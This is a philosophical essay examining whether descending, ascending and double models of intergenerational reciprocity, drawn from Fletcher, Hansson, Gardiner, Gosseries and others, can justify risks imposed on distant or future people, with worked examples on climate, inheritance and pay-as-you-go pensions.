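# Indirect and chain reciprocity as a justification for risks imposed on people who cannot reciprocate

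## Fair risk and the people who cannot return it

Risk imposition means acting so that someone else faces a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It is a normal part of living near other people. Drivers endanger pedestrians, households that burn coal endanger everyone downwind, and almost nobody asks permission first. Philosophers and legal theorists have therefore looked for a principle that separates the risks people may fairly impose on one another from those they may not. One intuitive principle is reciprocity. I may expose you to a danger because you expose me to a similar one, and we both do better for having that freedom. But some of the people we endanger can do nothing comparable to us or for us, because they live far away with few means or do not exist yet. Theories of indirect reciprocity are meant to cover these cases by linking people in chains, so that a person who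 received something from one party repays it to another.

### The argument from mutual risk

Suppose Ann and Ben live in the same town and both drive to work. Each raises the other's chance of dying in a collision, and neither asked the other's permission. Still, if Ben drives carefully, it would be odd for Ann to complain that he wrongs her by driving.

1. Mutual exposure: each driver exposes the others to a chance of injury.
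2. Rough equality: these exposures are of about the same size.
3. Shared gain: each driver is better off with the practice of driving, dangers included, than without it.
4. So no driver has a complaint of unfairness merely because the others drive in the normal way.

This justification does not cover drunk driving, because a drunk driver adds a danger that the others do not add in return. It also does not require consent, which is an advantage because nobody could drive or light a fire if every resident could veto every small risk.

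The legal theorist Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that liability for accidents depends on whether people expose each other to roughly equal risks. Victims may recover damages for injuries from "nonreciprocal risks", which are greater in degree and different in order from the risks the victims themselves impose. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other, but a homeowner under the flight path does not endanger the planes, so a plane's owner must pay if it falls on the house.

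Fletcher argues that a nonreciprocal risk calls for compensation, not that the pilot must stay on the ground. He accepts that society may often need to distribute risk unequally. But compensation requires somebody to be around to pay when the harm arrives. Fletcher also measures reciprocity within a "community of risks", and the choice of community can determine whether a risk counts as reciprocal. Keeping a pet is reciprocal among residents at large, ordinary driving is reciprocal among ordinary drivers, and negligent driving might even be reciprocal among negligent drivers. Almost any risk looks reciprocal if the community is limited narrowly enough to the people who create it.

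Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, begins with a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to face risks from other people's actions. A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough to override this right, because society could then endanger one person to enrich another. Requiring each separate risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict, because it would stop all traffic, since a stranger's driving does not benefit me. Mutual permission to drive solves that case, but it only lets people swap one risk for the same risk.

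Hansson's next example has two factories. You live near one that makes a product you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. Another factory, far away, makes something you do use, and one of its neighbours uses the product made near you. You and that neighbour have in effect exchanged risks and benefits without meeting, and Hansson notes that such exchanges sometimes run through much more complicated chains. He adds a condition of justice to address a society in which one class lives in safety while another does the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Under the finished criterion, people may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, revised 2022), he suggests that such a system may also have to remove or offset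 inequalities that come from disease and disability.

This version replaces rough equality of exposure with a fair share of the advantages. A person who endangers nobody can therefore still fall within the criterion, provided the system treats her well enough, so it accommodates people who cannot return a risk better than Fletcher's does. It also requires anyone who wants to endanger a particular Ms. Smith to give reasons for exposing her, and a favourable total of costs and benefits across the population is not such a reason.

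### Where the premises fail

Between people in distant countries, the main problem is that the risks are not roughly equal. Greenhouse gases affect the climate everywhere, so a farmer in a poor country who burns fuel exposes a commuter in a rich one to some risk. But the philosopher Gardiner (2006) pointed out in *A Perfect Moral Storm* that the exposures are lopsided. Richer nations are responsible for most past and current emissions. Poorer nations appear more vulnerable, because more of their economic activity depends on the climate and they have less money to cope with damage, and they are badly placed to hold the rich to account. Shared gain is also uncertain. Still, these are failures of degree, because the parties are alive at the same time and trade, policy or compensation could in principle correct the balance.

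A six-year-old is exposed to danger from cars but doesn't drive, so the exposure isn't mutual at any single moment. (Fletcher does count children, along with pets and friends, among the mild hazards that households impose on their neighbours.) Exposure may still be mutual over a whole life, because the child will probably drive one day and today's drivers were once children. In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile and Sacconi (2026) distinguish age groups, which people pass through, from birth cohorts, which people belong to for life. On a common view, treating age groups differently can even out over a lifetime, but treating cohorts differently cannot. Dennis McKerlie, whose work they discuss, objects that an inequality between young and old may be unjust even if it is later reversed. The lifetime argument also requires the danger to stay about the same from one cohort to the next. If a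 hazard is growing, today's children will bear more of it than their parents did at any age.

Some people not yet born will belong to overlapping generations, which are alive together for some time, and others to nonoverlapping generations, which never are. Someone born twenty years from now will overlap with many people living today. When today's thirty-year-olds are seventy, she will be twenty and perhaps driving, and her contemporaries will have some say in how well the old live. Mutual exposure still occurs in her case, but it is delayed. Rough equality is much harder to defend, since a lasting hazard that we leave behind affects her entire life, while anything she does to us affects only the end of ours.

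There is no mutual exposure to risk, and so no rough equality, between people now living and those born after they have all died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent asymmetry of power. Present people can narrow the options of remote generations, who cannot affect how present lives go, at least on views that tie well-being partly to a person's own experience. Some philosophers, however, hold that the dead have interests which later people can still damage. Present people's power extends far into the future. Gardiner quotes the climate scientist David Archer's best estimate that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and 7 percent after a hundred thousand.

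Of the three premises, only half of one, shared gain, holds for these people. They may profit from what we build, but we gain nothing from the risks they take. Even their profit is hard to establish, because large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. According to European Commission figures cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. A person born in 2200 may likewise exist only because of the policy that endangers her, and it is then hard to say that the policy left her better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is the nonidentity problem. A defender of Hansson's criterion might avoid it by judging her share against a fixed standard of a decent life, but that would abandon the simple comparison that made the driving case persuasive.

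### The non-reciprocity problem

The non-reciprocity problem is the objection that justice as reciprocity cannot cover future people because they can do nothing for us or to us. It is most severe for theories that treat justice as a bargain for mutual advantage. The central difficulty, as *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) describes it, is that the present generation gains nothing by saving for later ones, and later ones cannot threaten it.

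People's inability to reciprocate supports opposite conclusions under different starting assumptions. If duties of justice arise only from bargains, people with nothing to offer have no claim of justice, so leaving them a hazard does them no injustice. Fletcher and Hansson start instead from a claim to security. On their view, the claim still holds when reciprocity fails, so the risk needs some other defence or the victim is due compensation. A bargain theorist would therefore want indirect reciprocity to establish a duty towards future people, while someone who starts from a right against exposure would want it to establish a permission to put them at risk. Showing that we owe future people something does not establish that permission.

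Gardiner's "pure intergenerational problem" is the non-reciprocity problem in its starkest form. He builds it by comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by polluting whatever the rest do, although all of them prefer general restraint to general pollution. Contemporaries can often escape by agreeing on enforceable penalties. Gardiner replaces the parties with generations, no two of which are ever alive together, and makes two claims about them:

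- Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
- Each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

The word "almost" is needed because the first generation has no predecessors whose restraint could benefit it, so it only loses by complying. If it refuses, the next generation inherits the pollution and has no reason to comply either, and the same is true of each generation after it. The generations also can't agree on penalties, because the polluters are dead before their victims are born. Gardiner concludes that the usual notions of reciprocity are unavailable here, as are the other standard ways out of a prisoner's dilemma.

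How much this proves depends on the assumptions. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner states them for a closely related model, in which generations do not overlap and each cares only about what happens within its own time. Each generation then produces too many goods whose benefits come early and whose costs come late, and too few of the opposite kind. The costs accumulate, and eventually a generation in serious trouble may feel entitled to push burdens onto its successors in self-defence. But Gardiner doubts that living people are this indifferent, and puts more of the blame on institutions that fail to reflect people's concern. Real generations also overlap, which he thinks complicates the problem without removing it. If the model's assumptions held, self-interest alone would not protect remote generations, but this does not settle whether we owe them anything.

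Some writers accept that future people cannot reciprocate, and conclude either that they fall outside justice or that justice must rest on something besides reciprocity. Gentile and Sacconi report that David Heyd appeals to a weaker ideal of solidarity with the future. One can also argue that future people do benefit us, for instance because present investment depends on expecting them to exist. A third response replaces direct reciprocity with indirect reciprocity. Joseph Heath links successive generations through a chain of cooperation, and *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity* (Gosseries 2009) distinguishes descending, ascending and double versions. On the descending version, we owe the next generation something because we received something from the previous one.

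### Three patterns of giving

The basic patterns are easiest to see with letters for the parties and arrows for what they give.

- Direct reciprocity: A → B → A. A gives to B, and B gives back to A.
- Indirect reciprocity: A → B → C. A gives to B, and B discharges the debt by giving to C.
- Chain reciprocity: A → B → C → D, and so on. Each party passes something to the next, which connects A with D although they never meet.

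In the indirect pattern, A benefits B, who then benefits C. A gets nothing back and C has given nothing, so a theory has to explain why B's debt to A should become a debt to C. Hansson's factories avoid this difficulty because the chain forms a loop in which everyone is alive and receives something in exchange for the danger. A chain of generations that only passes things forward never returns anything to its first member.

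Biologists usually use "indirect reciprocity" to mean that A helps B, and C, who has seen or heard of it, helps A. Because the return depends on A's reputation, A has a selfish reason to be generous. This also requires observers who are around in time to reward A, and the unborn are not. The biologists' nearest equivalent to the philosophers' idea is generalised reciprocity, also known as upstream reciprocity or paying it forward, in which B helps C because A helped B. Evidence that people reward a good reputation is therefore weak evidence that they would keep a chain of reciprocity going across generations.

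### What to ask of a repair

The questions below are for assessing the claim that indirect reciprocity makes a risk fair to people who can never return it. They are best taken in order, since there is no point asking how much a chain of reciprocity requires of people before knowing who belongs to it.

1. Which chain does the claim rely on? Who gave what to whom, and are the people in danger among its members?
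2. Why does receiving something create a debt to a third party, and how large is the debt?
3. Does a duty to pass on benefits say anything about danger? A generation can leave its successors richer and less safe at once.
4. Would the chain hold if one generation could gain by breaking it?
5. Where the chain gives out, does some other ground protect the people exposed?
6. Does the argument still work for the actual population and the actual hazard, whether the people live in a distant country now or will be born two centuries from now?

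## Grounding a duty in what was inherited: the descending model

The descending model applies the pattern A → B → C to generations. People start life with roads, vaccines, laws and a language that earlier people made or maintained. They cannot repay most of those people, who are dead, so they leave something to the next generation instead.

### The two maxims

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, divides the model into a reason for the duty and a measure of its size.

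- Justificatory maxim: the current generation owes the next one something because it received something from the previous one.
- Substantive maxim: it must pass on a capital at least equivalent to the one it inherited.

"Capital" here includes technology, institutions, culture and the natural environment as well as buildings and machines. Gosseries compares only the total amount and sets aside its composition. He gives a family example in *The Egalitarian case* (2005): grandparents paid for their children's university studies, and those children, now parents themselves, pay for their own children's studies "in return". The students have done nothing for their parents to earn this, and the model does not require it.

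Suppose a generation inherits a stock worth 100 and adds 30 through its own work, so that it has 130. The least it must hand on is 100. It may consume the whole 30, and if it leaves 130 instead, that is generosity. Leaving 99 would be an injustice. In Gosseries's terms the model prohibits "dissavings", where a generation passes on less than it inherited, and merely permits "savings", where it passes on more. (These are totals, so they take no account of how many people will share the stock.)

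The minimum each generation must pass on also changes with each transfer. If our generation does leave 130, its successors inherit 130 and must pass on at least that much. Our voluntary gift therefore increases what every later generation owes.

### Bourgeois, Barry and Page

The French politician Léon Bourgeois built a political doctrine on a similar idea. He argued in *Solidarité* (1896) that our language, thoughts, institutions and even our bodies are an inheritance that our ancestors slowly accumulated. He also wrote that other people's illnesses constantly threaten my health and mine threaten theirs, so we endanger each other much as two drivers in the same town do. According to La Vie des idées (2008), his followers, the solidarists, held that people owe a debt to one another, to earlier generations and to later ones.

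Because nobody agreed to this debt, Bourgeois borrowed from law the idea of a quasi-contract, an obligation that arises without an agreement, such as the duty to return a payment received by mistake. Chassagnon, Chapas and Haned (2026), in *Social debt and the quasi-contract*, explain that the terms of this quasi-contract are the ones people would have adopted if they had discussed them beforehand as free and equal. They accept that one can reasonably question how the debt would be calculated. They also find a gap in the argument, because Bourgeois moves from the fact that people depend on one another to the conclusion that they owe one another something, which requires a further premise.

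The political philosopher Brian Barry looked for that premise in his 1979 essay "Justice as Reciprocity" but was not persuaded that he had found it. John Rawls, whose theory of justice dominated the subject, had at first explained saving for the future by assuming that people care about their descendants. Barry objected, Gentile and Sacconi report, that a principle of justice cannot depend on parental feeling. A debt for what one has received would avoid this difficulty, since it would bind even people who have no children or don't much care about them.

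Edward Page's *Climate Change, Justice and Future Generations* has a chapter on the non-reciprocity problem, and in *Fairness on the Day after Tomorrow* (2007) he examines what two forms of reciprocity, mutual advantage and fair play, can contribute to the entitlements of future people under climate change. Mutual advantage runs into the non-reciprocity problem again. Fair play, the idea that those who enjoy the benefits of a cooperative practice should do their part in keeping it going, fits the descending model much better. A generation that grew up in a stable climate and leaves a badly damaged one has taken the benefit without doing its part, whether or not its victims can retaliate.

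### Why an unrequested gift should create a debt

Barry gave a counterexample to the idea that receiving a benefit creates a duty to pass on something similar. If a stranger offers me a toffee apple out of the blue and I eat it, I do not acquire even a small obligation to give toffee apples to others. An inheritance seems an even weaker basis for such a duty, because I could have refused the apple but had no choice about being born in a country with sewers.

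Gosseries replies that a generation which only takes is a free rider, profiting from the sacrifices of earlier generations. On this view, the wrong lies in exploiting the people who kept the system going rather than in accepting the gift. The reply is convincing for something like a public water supply, which several generations of taxpayers paid to build and repair. People who use it all their lives and let the pipes rot seem to take advantage of somebody.

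The argument is less convincing where nobody made a sacrifice. People before the industrial age left the climate largely as they found it, but mainly because they could not change it much, so they gave nothing up for us. A defender could say that receiving a benefit is enough, even without a sacrifice, and the justificatory maxim mentions only receipt. But without a sacrifice there is nobody to exploit, and the toffee apple is again a fair comparison. This matters because a stable climate is among the things the model's supporters most want it to protect.

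The free-rider reply also depends on generations sharing a practice. Reglitz, in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational justice*, argues that theories which derive justice from social practices cannot account for some or perhaps all duties between generations, because the practices these theories rely on do not exist between generations. A supporter of the chain could answer that a practice can outlast its members. A university, for example, may keep the same library for four centuries although its founders never met its present students. This answer suits continuous institutions with identifiable members, but it is harder to believe of humanity as a whole, where much of what one generation does for the next is a by-product of what it does for itself.

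### Repaying a third party and owing the dead

A debtor normally owes her creditor, so if B received something from A and gives to C, perhaps B still owes A and discharges that debt by giving to C. Gosseries argues that this reading commits us to obligations towards the dead, and that these make sense only if the dead exist in some way that matters morally. Many people do not believe they do. An individual may plant trees for the sake of her ancestors, but a liberal state should be neutral between its citizens' metaphysical views, so it could not easily justify a carbon tax by what it owes the dead.

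Gosseries makes clear that the objection applies only if B's duty to C depends on a duty to A. One can drop that link and say that B owes C directly, but then one must explain why it should matter to C that B received something from A.

Gosseries finds one explanation in Bourgeois. In this account, the first generations owned everything outright and could have wasted it, but some of their successors left what they had to all future generations, not only the next one. Over time the inheritance became the common property of every generation, so we must preserve it because it belongs to our successors as much as to us. As before, nobody may pass on less than they inherited, but the reason is now ownership instead of gratitude or fairness. This version has the advantage of including remote generations from the start. But it works only if we have to respect the wishes of the people who made those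 bequests, so, as Gosseries points out, it still depends on our owing something to the dead.

*Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) defends indirect reciprocity within contractualism, which holds that principles of justice must be justifiable to everyone subject to them. Cormack observes that later people can continue or abandon the projects of the dead and honour or ruin their reputations, and that our successors will have the same power over us. This suggests a reply that a neutral state could use. Living people have an interest now in their projects surviving them, whatever one believes about the dead. States can defend enforcing wills in much the same way. The weakness of this reply is that it doesn't settle how much we should leave. My interest in having my work continued is a reason to leave successors who are able and willing to continue it, which might take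 much less than 100 or considerably more.

A theory that begins with a debt to one's parents' generation also has to explain why repayment should go to the children. Many of our benefactors are still alive when we can repay them, and they may need care. Gosseries makes the direction of repayment a separate test for every model of reciprocity between generations.

### First generations

The first people in the chain received nothing from anyone, so the justificatory maxim gives them no duty. Gosseries objects that the model cannot explain what would be wrong if they squandered most of what they had to begin with.

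This puzzle bears on actual policy as well as prehistory because, as Gosseries also notes, every generation can count as a first generation for the goods it invents or discovers. In the example, these goods are the added 30. The generation that developed antibiotics had inherited none. The descending model would have allowed it to use them so carelessly that resistant bacteria made them worthless to everyone afterwards, provided the rest of the stock still came to 100. Most people would think this seriously wronged those who later died of infections.

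A better reply is that nobody invents anything from scratch. The scientists who developed antibiotics relied on inherited microbiology, laboratories and universities, and Bourgeois would have said that even their thoughts were partly inherited. If the inherited 100 helped to produce the additional 30, the debt may extend to some of the 30. That is plausible, but it changes the substantive maxim, because a generation would then owe a return on its inheritance as well as the inheritance itself. It is also hard to see how anyone would work out which share of a discovery belongs to the past. Without some such change, though, the duty does not extend to what is new.

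### People who give nothing back

Gosseries's most general objection tests reciprocity among people who are alive at the same time. He considers someone with several severe disabilities from birth, who will contribute less to society than society spends on her. Most of us think that justice requires us to care for her, but not because she or anyone else has given us something, and we don't base the amount of care on what she gives back. If reciprocity gives the wrong answer in this case, Gosseries questions why it should be at the centre of justice between generations.

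Reciprocity binds only those who are able to make a return, so the disabled person has not failed in any duty. But this reply does not address the worry, which was about what others owe her.

The descending model in particular has a stronger reply. C can have a claim without contributing anything, because the claim rests on what B received from A. A disabled person born into the next generation is as much a recipient as anyone else in it. The objection is more damaging to direct reciprocity, where each person's claim depends on her own contribution. Still, the maxims only fix what one generation as a whole must leave to another. The next generation could receive its full 100 and spend none of it on her. To secure her share, we would need a principle of need or equality.

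A principle that lets need give a person a claim without any return may do more than fill this gap. It might protect future people in the same way, and then their protection would not depend on a chain of reciprocity. A defender can reply that the same duty may have two grounds, and that people who are unmoved by need might still accept that they should honor their debts. But the chain was meant to supply a duty where no other ground was available, and it is less necessary if need already supplies one.

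### Inheriting little, or inheriting damage

The model ties each generation's duty to what it happened to receive. To show what this implies, Gosseries (2011), in *A Justiça Intergeracional e A Metáfora do Refúgio de Montanha*, compares generations to groups of hikers who use an unstaffed mountain hut one after another. Some huts have a rule that hikers must leave the place as they found it, which corresponds to the descending model. Others require hikers to leave it better, or only to leave it clean and tidy, which corresponds to a duty to leave later people enough for their basic needs. Gosseries calls a rule "cleronomic" if it defines what we owe by what we inherited.

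The table applies these rules to a generation that adds 30 of its own. In the right-hand column, its predecessors broke the rule and left only 80. The figure of 90 for "enough" is arbitrary.

| Rule | Least owed after inheriting 100 | Least owed after inheriting 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave as much as you inherited (descending model) | 100 | 80 |
| Leave more than you inherited | More than 100 | More than 80 |
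| Leave enough, set at 90 | 90 | 90 |

Under the descending model, one default lowers the minimum that every later generation must pass on. Even if they all comply, the stock may stay at 80 forever, and it will recover only if some of them choose to give more than they must. The rule about leaving enough avoids this problem, but it allows a generation that inherited 100 to run the stock down to 90, and it places the entire burden of repair on the generation after the default.

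That last point gives the descending model some appeal. People who inherit a damaged world did not damage it, and Gosseries asks, in discussing a Lockean theory, why they should pay for the repair any more than their successors should. On that theory, each generation must leave the next at least as much as the next would have inherited if the earlier generation had not affected the world. If all future warming came from our ancestors' emissions and none from ours, we would have no special duty under that theory to make up for it. Gosseries says it is not entirely clear what a supporter of indirect reciprocity would hold in the same case. Suppose we inherit 100, and warming already under way destroys 20 of it in our lifetime. On a literal reading, we still owe 100 and must replace the loss. But if the hazard counts as part of what we inherited, our inheritance was worth at most 80.

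### Is the model too undemanding for climate change?

Several rival theories require more saving than the descending model, at least some of the time. Utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare, would have our generation invest much of the added 30, since investment can give later people more than we lose. Rawls also requires saving until a society can support just institutions, and after that his principle is the same as the descending one. Gosseries, by contrast, argues on egalitarian grounds that a generation that has reached that stage should normally give the surplus of 30 to the worst-off people now alive instead of passing it on.

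Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, starts from the view that failing to fight climate change wrongs future people and that an adequate theory must explain why. She thinks indirect reciprocity demands too little to explain this. In her main example, generation A destroys 20 percent of the world and leaves B the rest. On one interpretation, B may treat C as A treated B and destroy 20 percent of what remains. If every generation does this, a stock of 100 falls to 80, then 64, and is below 11 after ten generations. On another interpretation, B must pass on everything it received. Karnein accepts that this would limit present emissions, but she argues that it relies on a separate idea of preserving the world as we found it. She does not count it as reciprocity because A's behaviour towards B included the destruction.

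Her objection is weaker against Gosseries's version. Under his substantive maxim, what B owes depends on how much B received, not on how A behaved. B received 80 and therefore owes 80, just as a borrower must repay the sum she borrowed even if the lender had wasted the rest of his fortune. The idea of an equivalent return is enough to reach that answer.

The model is still undemanding in another way, because the maxim covers only the total. A generation that inherits 100 and adds 30 in machines and knowledge can destroy 30 worth of forests and stable climate and still hand on 100. Enough economic growth would then make pollution permissible. To rule this out, one would have to show that some parts of the inheritance are irreplaceable, and we can't tell from the two maxims which parts those are.

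One could instead ask what B would reasonably have wanted from A, and require B to give that to C. Gentile and Sacconi explain that Rawls adopted a principle of this kind after he gave up the assumption about parental concern: each generation should save at the rate it would have wanted earlier generations to follow. B might then owe more than the 80 it received. But Karnein points out that once we know what people may reasonably expect of their predecessors, we can ask directly what future people may reasonably expect of us, and what A actually did no longer matters. She makes a similar criticism of Jörg Tremmel, who holds that each generation must not obstruct the progress that accumulated knowledge brings, because the previous generation did not obstruct it. Tremmel would presumably hold this even if earlier people had obstructed it, so the duty depends on the value of progress. These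 criticisms seem right, because B cannot return a benefit that it should have received but didn't.

Karnein's other objection is that the duty extends only to the generation immediately after us. One reply is that the next generation has the same duty to the one after it, so each generation is protected in turn. This works for a library or a sewer system, whose condition each generation can check before handing it on, but it works badly for damage that appears late. Karnein notes that inaction on climate change might benefit our immediate successors and do much more harm three generations on. Suppose that the first three generations each hand on a stock that appears to be worth 100, and the fourth finds that slow changes in the climate have reduced it to 60. By their own accounts, the first three all complied. For those accounts to reflect the loss, they would have had to subtract it from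 the stock's value long before anyone felt it.

### Fritsch's asymmetrical reciprocity

Matthias Fritsch offers a richer version of the model in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*. He keeps the claim that we are responsible for future people because we are indebted to past ones. But because the return goes to a third party, he thinks the debt lends itself to being combined with concern for that party's well-being. He draws on care ethics, a tradition that starts from people's dependence on one another. Karnein comments that the arguments in a 2010 manuscript of Fritsch's mainly concern generations that overlap, but the published chapter is explicitly about responsibilities to generations that do not overlap with ours.

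Concern for C would help with several of the difficulties above. It gives B a reason to benefit C in particular, to pass on more than 100 if C will need 120 to cope with a harsher climate, and to worry about a loss that will only appear in a century. But it is then unclear what the debt still contributes. If C needs 120, reciprocity accounts for 100 and concern for the other 20. Concern would also apply even if B had inherited nothing and so owed no debt.

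Fritsch could answer that concern alone looks optional, like charity, and that the debt makes it a duty. Karnein has since moved closer to reciprocity in a 2022 account, described by Gentile and Sacconi, in which earlier and later generations contribute to shared goals as members of one long cooperative project. Fritsch's answer depends on whether receiving an inheritance creates an obligation. The best argument that it does is the one about free riding, which is weakest for a stable climate because our ancestors gave up nothing to leave us one.

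## Grounding a duty in support for the old: the ascending and double models

The free-riding argument for the descending model is weakest where our ancestors gave nothing up for us. People who raise children or pay for others' pensions do give up money and years of work, and they are often still alive when they need something in return. The ascending and double models start from these sacrifices. In both, the young owe something to people older than themselves, which suits pensions well but makes the models much less useful to people not yet born.

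### A pension over three generations

In a pay-as-you-go pension scheme, the state pays today's pensioners directly from today's workers' contributions, without building up a fund. Suppose there are three generations of ten people each, born about thirty years apart.

1. G1 has retired, G2 is working and G3 is at school. Each member of G2 pays 10, and each member of G1 receives 10.
2. Thirty years later G1 has died, G2 has retired and G3 is working. Each member of G3 pays 10, and each member of G2 receives 10.
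3. After another thirty years G3 retires and depends on a fourth generation, which did not exist when G2 made its payments.

G2 supports G1 but gets its pension from G3. If arrows point from giver to recipient, the chain is G4 → G3 → G2 → G1. Sá Valente argues in *Ageing as Equals*, a doctoral thesis on justice in retirement, that pension funds also follow this pattern, because savers really accumulate a promise that younger people will later provide them with goods and services.

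The literature contains two reasons why G2 owes G1 support: the backward-looking reason that G1 supported its own elders, and the forward-looking reason that G2 gives support on the understanding that G3 will do the same for G2. Gosseries (2005) uses both, but his general statement of the model is backward-looking, and the "understanding" appears only in his pension example. Sá Valente also adopts the backward-looking reason as the justificatory maxim. His substantive maxim is that we owe our parents' generation at least as much as it transferred to its own parents.

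The two reasons give different results at the ends of the chain. Suppose G1 grew old before anyone had set up a pension scheme and never paid into one. G2 then has no duty to support G1 under the backward-looking reason, but has one under the forward-looking reason as long as it can expect G3 to pay. Suppose instead that G1 paid in full, but G2 learns that G3 will abolish the scheme. The forward-looking reason allows G2 to stop at once and leave G1 with nothing, while the backward-looking reason still requires G2 to pay because G1 did.

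The backward-looking reason seems the better one here. The forward-looking reason also leaves it unclear why G3 should honour an understanding that it never joined. The obvious explanation, that G2 paid its share, is the backward-looking reason again. *Intergenerational Justice: Are We Measuring What Matters?* (Sá Valente and Gosseries, 2023) reports a 1983 House of Commons statement that combines the two. It held that workers could build up a moral claim to a pension by paying the current elderly at least as much as they expected to receive themselves. Workers' expectations set the minimum they must pay, and their payment creates the claim.

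Sá Valente calls a generation a "first rider" if, per head, it receives more from the next generation than it paid to the previous one, and a "last rider" if it receives less. The first pensioners in a new scheme are first riders, but later generations can be too. The words "at least" in the substantive maxim permit first riders and rule out last riders. Nobody has to start a pension scheme, but no generation may shrink an existing one.

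Suppose that, in the ascending model, G2 pays its parents 15 each instead of 10. G3 must then pay G2 at least 15, and G4 must pay G3 at least as much as G3 paid. A voluntary gift also raises later duties in the descending model, but the generation that makes the gift bears its cost. In the ascending model, that generation gets its money back from later people who had no say in the increase.

The ascending model also takes no account of how rich each generation is. Suppose members of G2 have incomes of 200 and those of G1 and G3 have 100. G2 paid G1 20 a head, a tenth of G2's income. G3 must now pay G2 20 a head, a fifth of a smaller income, even though G2 has been richer all its life. Sá Valente discusses a "peak generation" of this kind and tries two amendments. If children owe the full amount only when they can pay it, paying may still burden them unreasonably. If they owe it only when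 the generations are equally well off, the unfair result disappears, but the model then requires the same as equality already does.

### Repaying one's own upbringing

Cosandey argued in *La Faillite Coupable des Retraites* (2004) that pension schemes ignore the main contribution people make to their own retirement, which is raising the next generation. Two workers who earn the same wages and pay the same contributions get the same pension, even if one raised three children and the other raised none. The childless worker had more money and free time when young, and in old age lives partly on what the other worker's children pay. A one-page summary of the book, *The Self-Imposed Failure of Retirement Systems*, extends the complaint to private savings, since stocks and bonds are worth little in old age unless younger people want to buy them.

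Cosandey would make pensions depend on the number of children a person has raised or supported, so people without children could earn a pension by helping to pay for other people's children. He also blames existing pensions for the fall in birth rates, because he finds that fertility fell as pensions grew in France, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. Five national histories can't easily separate the effect of pensions from that of contraception or women's employment, which were changing too. But his complaint about fairness doesn't depend on this causal claim, since even if pensions had no effect on birth rates, parents would still have paid for something that childless workers got free.

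Gosseries finds a model of "double reciprocity" in Cosandey's work. Each generation owes something to the previous one for what it has received, and to the next one for what it will receive. G1 pays for G2's childhood and G2 pays for G1's old age, so the reciprocity is direct (A → B → A) and starts again with each new pair of generations. Sá Valente's substantive maxim for the model is that we owe our parents' generation at least as much as it transferred to us.

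Sá Valente defends double reciprocity partly because he thinks equality alone is an unstable basis for pensions. Suppose parents are slightly richer than their children, and a net gift of 1 from parents to children would make them equal. The parents could give 10 and get 9 back as a pension, or give 1 and get nothing back. Both arrangements produce equality, so equality provides no reason to keep the pension. But if children owe what they received, parents who gave 10 have a claim to 10.

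He also thinks that double reciprocity can avoid the inequality of the ascending model, which is partly right. Suppose each member of the rich G2 spent 12 on raising a child. In the ascending model, G2 can demand 20 from each member of the poorer G3, because that is what it gave G1. In the double model, it can demand only the 12 it spent. But repaying the 12 in full restores the gap that existed between G2 and G3 before G2 spent the money, so the double model keeps the pension from widening that gap but doesn't close it.

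Barry's question of why a gift should create a debt also applies here, since no child asks for an upbringing. Parents arguably have a duty to provide one because they brought a helpless person into the world. Cosandey's complaint is more convincing when it concerns contemporaries. A childless worker who draws a pension funded by other people's children is taking advantage of what those children's parents did, whether or not the children owe anything for their upbringing.

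### Which way the repayment should go

Gosseries uses the direction of repayment as a test for all three models. The direction is clearest in a loan, where the person who received the money repays the person who lent it. The table compares each model with this case, using G0 for the generation before G1.

| Model | Payment to explain | Did the payer receive the original benefit? | Did the recipient provide it? |
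|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | G2 gives to G3 | Yes, from G1 | No |
| Ascending | G2 gives to G1 | No, G0 received it | Yes |
| Double | G2 gives to G1 | Yes | Yes |

In the descending model, G2 is a plausible debtor, but G3 is not an obvious creditor. In the ascending model, G1 is a plausible creditor because it made a sacrifice, but G0 benefited from that sacrifice, and it is unclear why G0's debt should fall on G2.

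A defender of the ascending model could reply that G2 also benefited from G1's support for G0, because G2 would otherwise have had to support its grandparents. That might be true in a family where someone has to look after them. It is less convincing in general, because G2 was still at school when G1 was paying G0's pensions, and much of the cost would never have fallen on G2. A better reply is that G1 did its part in a common practice, and it would be unfair for G2 to leave just as G1's turn to benefit arrives. This reply relies on fair play, so it requires a practice that already exists.

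The double model most easily explains which way the duty runs, but it conflicts with the descending model over whether an upbringing is a loan or a repayment. Suppose parents spend 10 on a child. In the descending model, this settles the parents' debt for their own upbringing, so the child owes them nothing for it and will settle her own debt by raising the next generation. In the double model, the 10 is like a loan that the child repays when her parents are old. We cannot simply combine the models to get duties in both directions, because the child would then pay for the same upbringing twice. If we must choose between them, the choice determines whether the old or the young have the claim.

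### What the unborn can claim

In the ascending model, we owe support only to people older than ourselves, which excludes everyone not yet born. A generation that pays its parents' pensions in full while poisoning the groundwater for the next three centuries has therefore met all its obligations under the model. A woman born in 2200 will owe support to her elders and may claim it from her juniors, but she has no claim against us.

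The double model does slightly better if one includes the downward half of Gosseries's definition. A child born ten years from now may one day help to pay the pension of someone who is thirty today. On this view, today's thirty-year-olds owe her something in return, perhaps her upbringing. But people born after we have all died will not help to pay our pensions, so we owe them nothing in exchange. If we leave out the downward half and consider only what the young owe the old, even the child born in ten years has no claim.

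G2 pays for G3's upbringing, G3 pays for G4's, and so on for as long as people have children. This chain does not give G2 duties to later generations, because each generation owes only what its own exchange with its neighbours requires. G3 will need clean water to raise G4 well, but if the water stays clean until G3 has finished paying G2's pensions, the exchange between G2 and G3 gives G2 no reason to care what happens to it afterwards. Pensioners have a strategic reason to want prosperous workers only while they are alive to collect their pensions.

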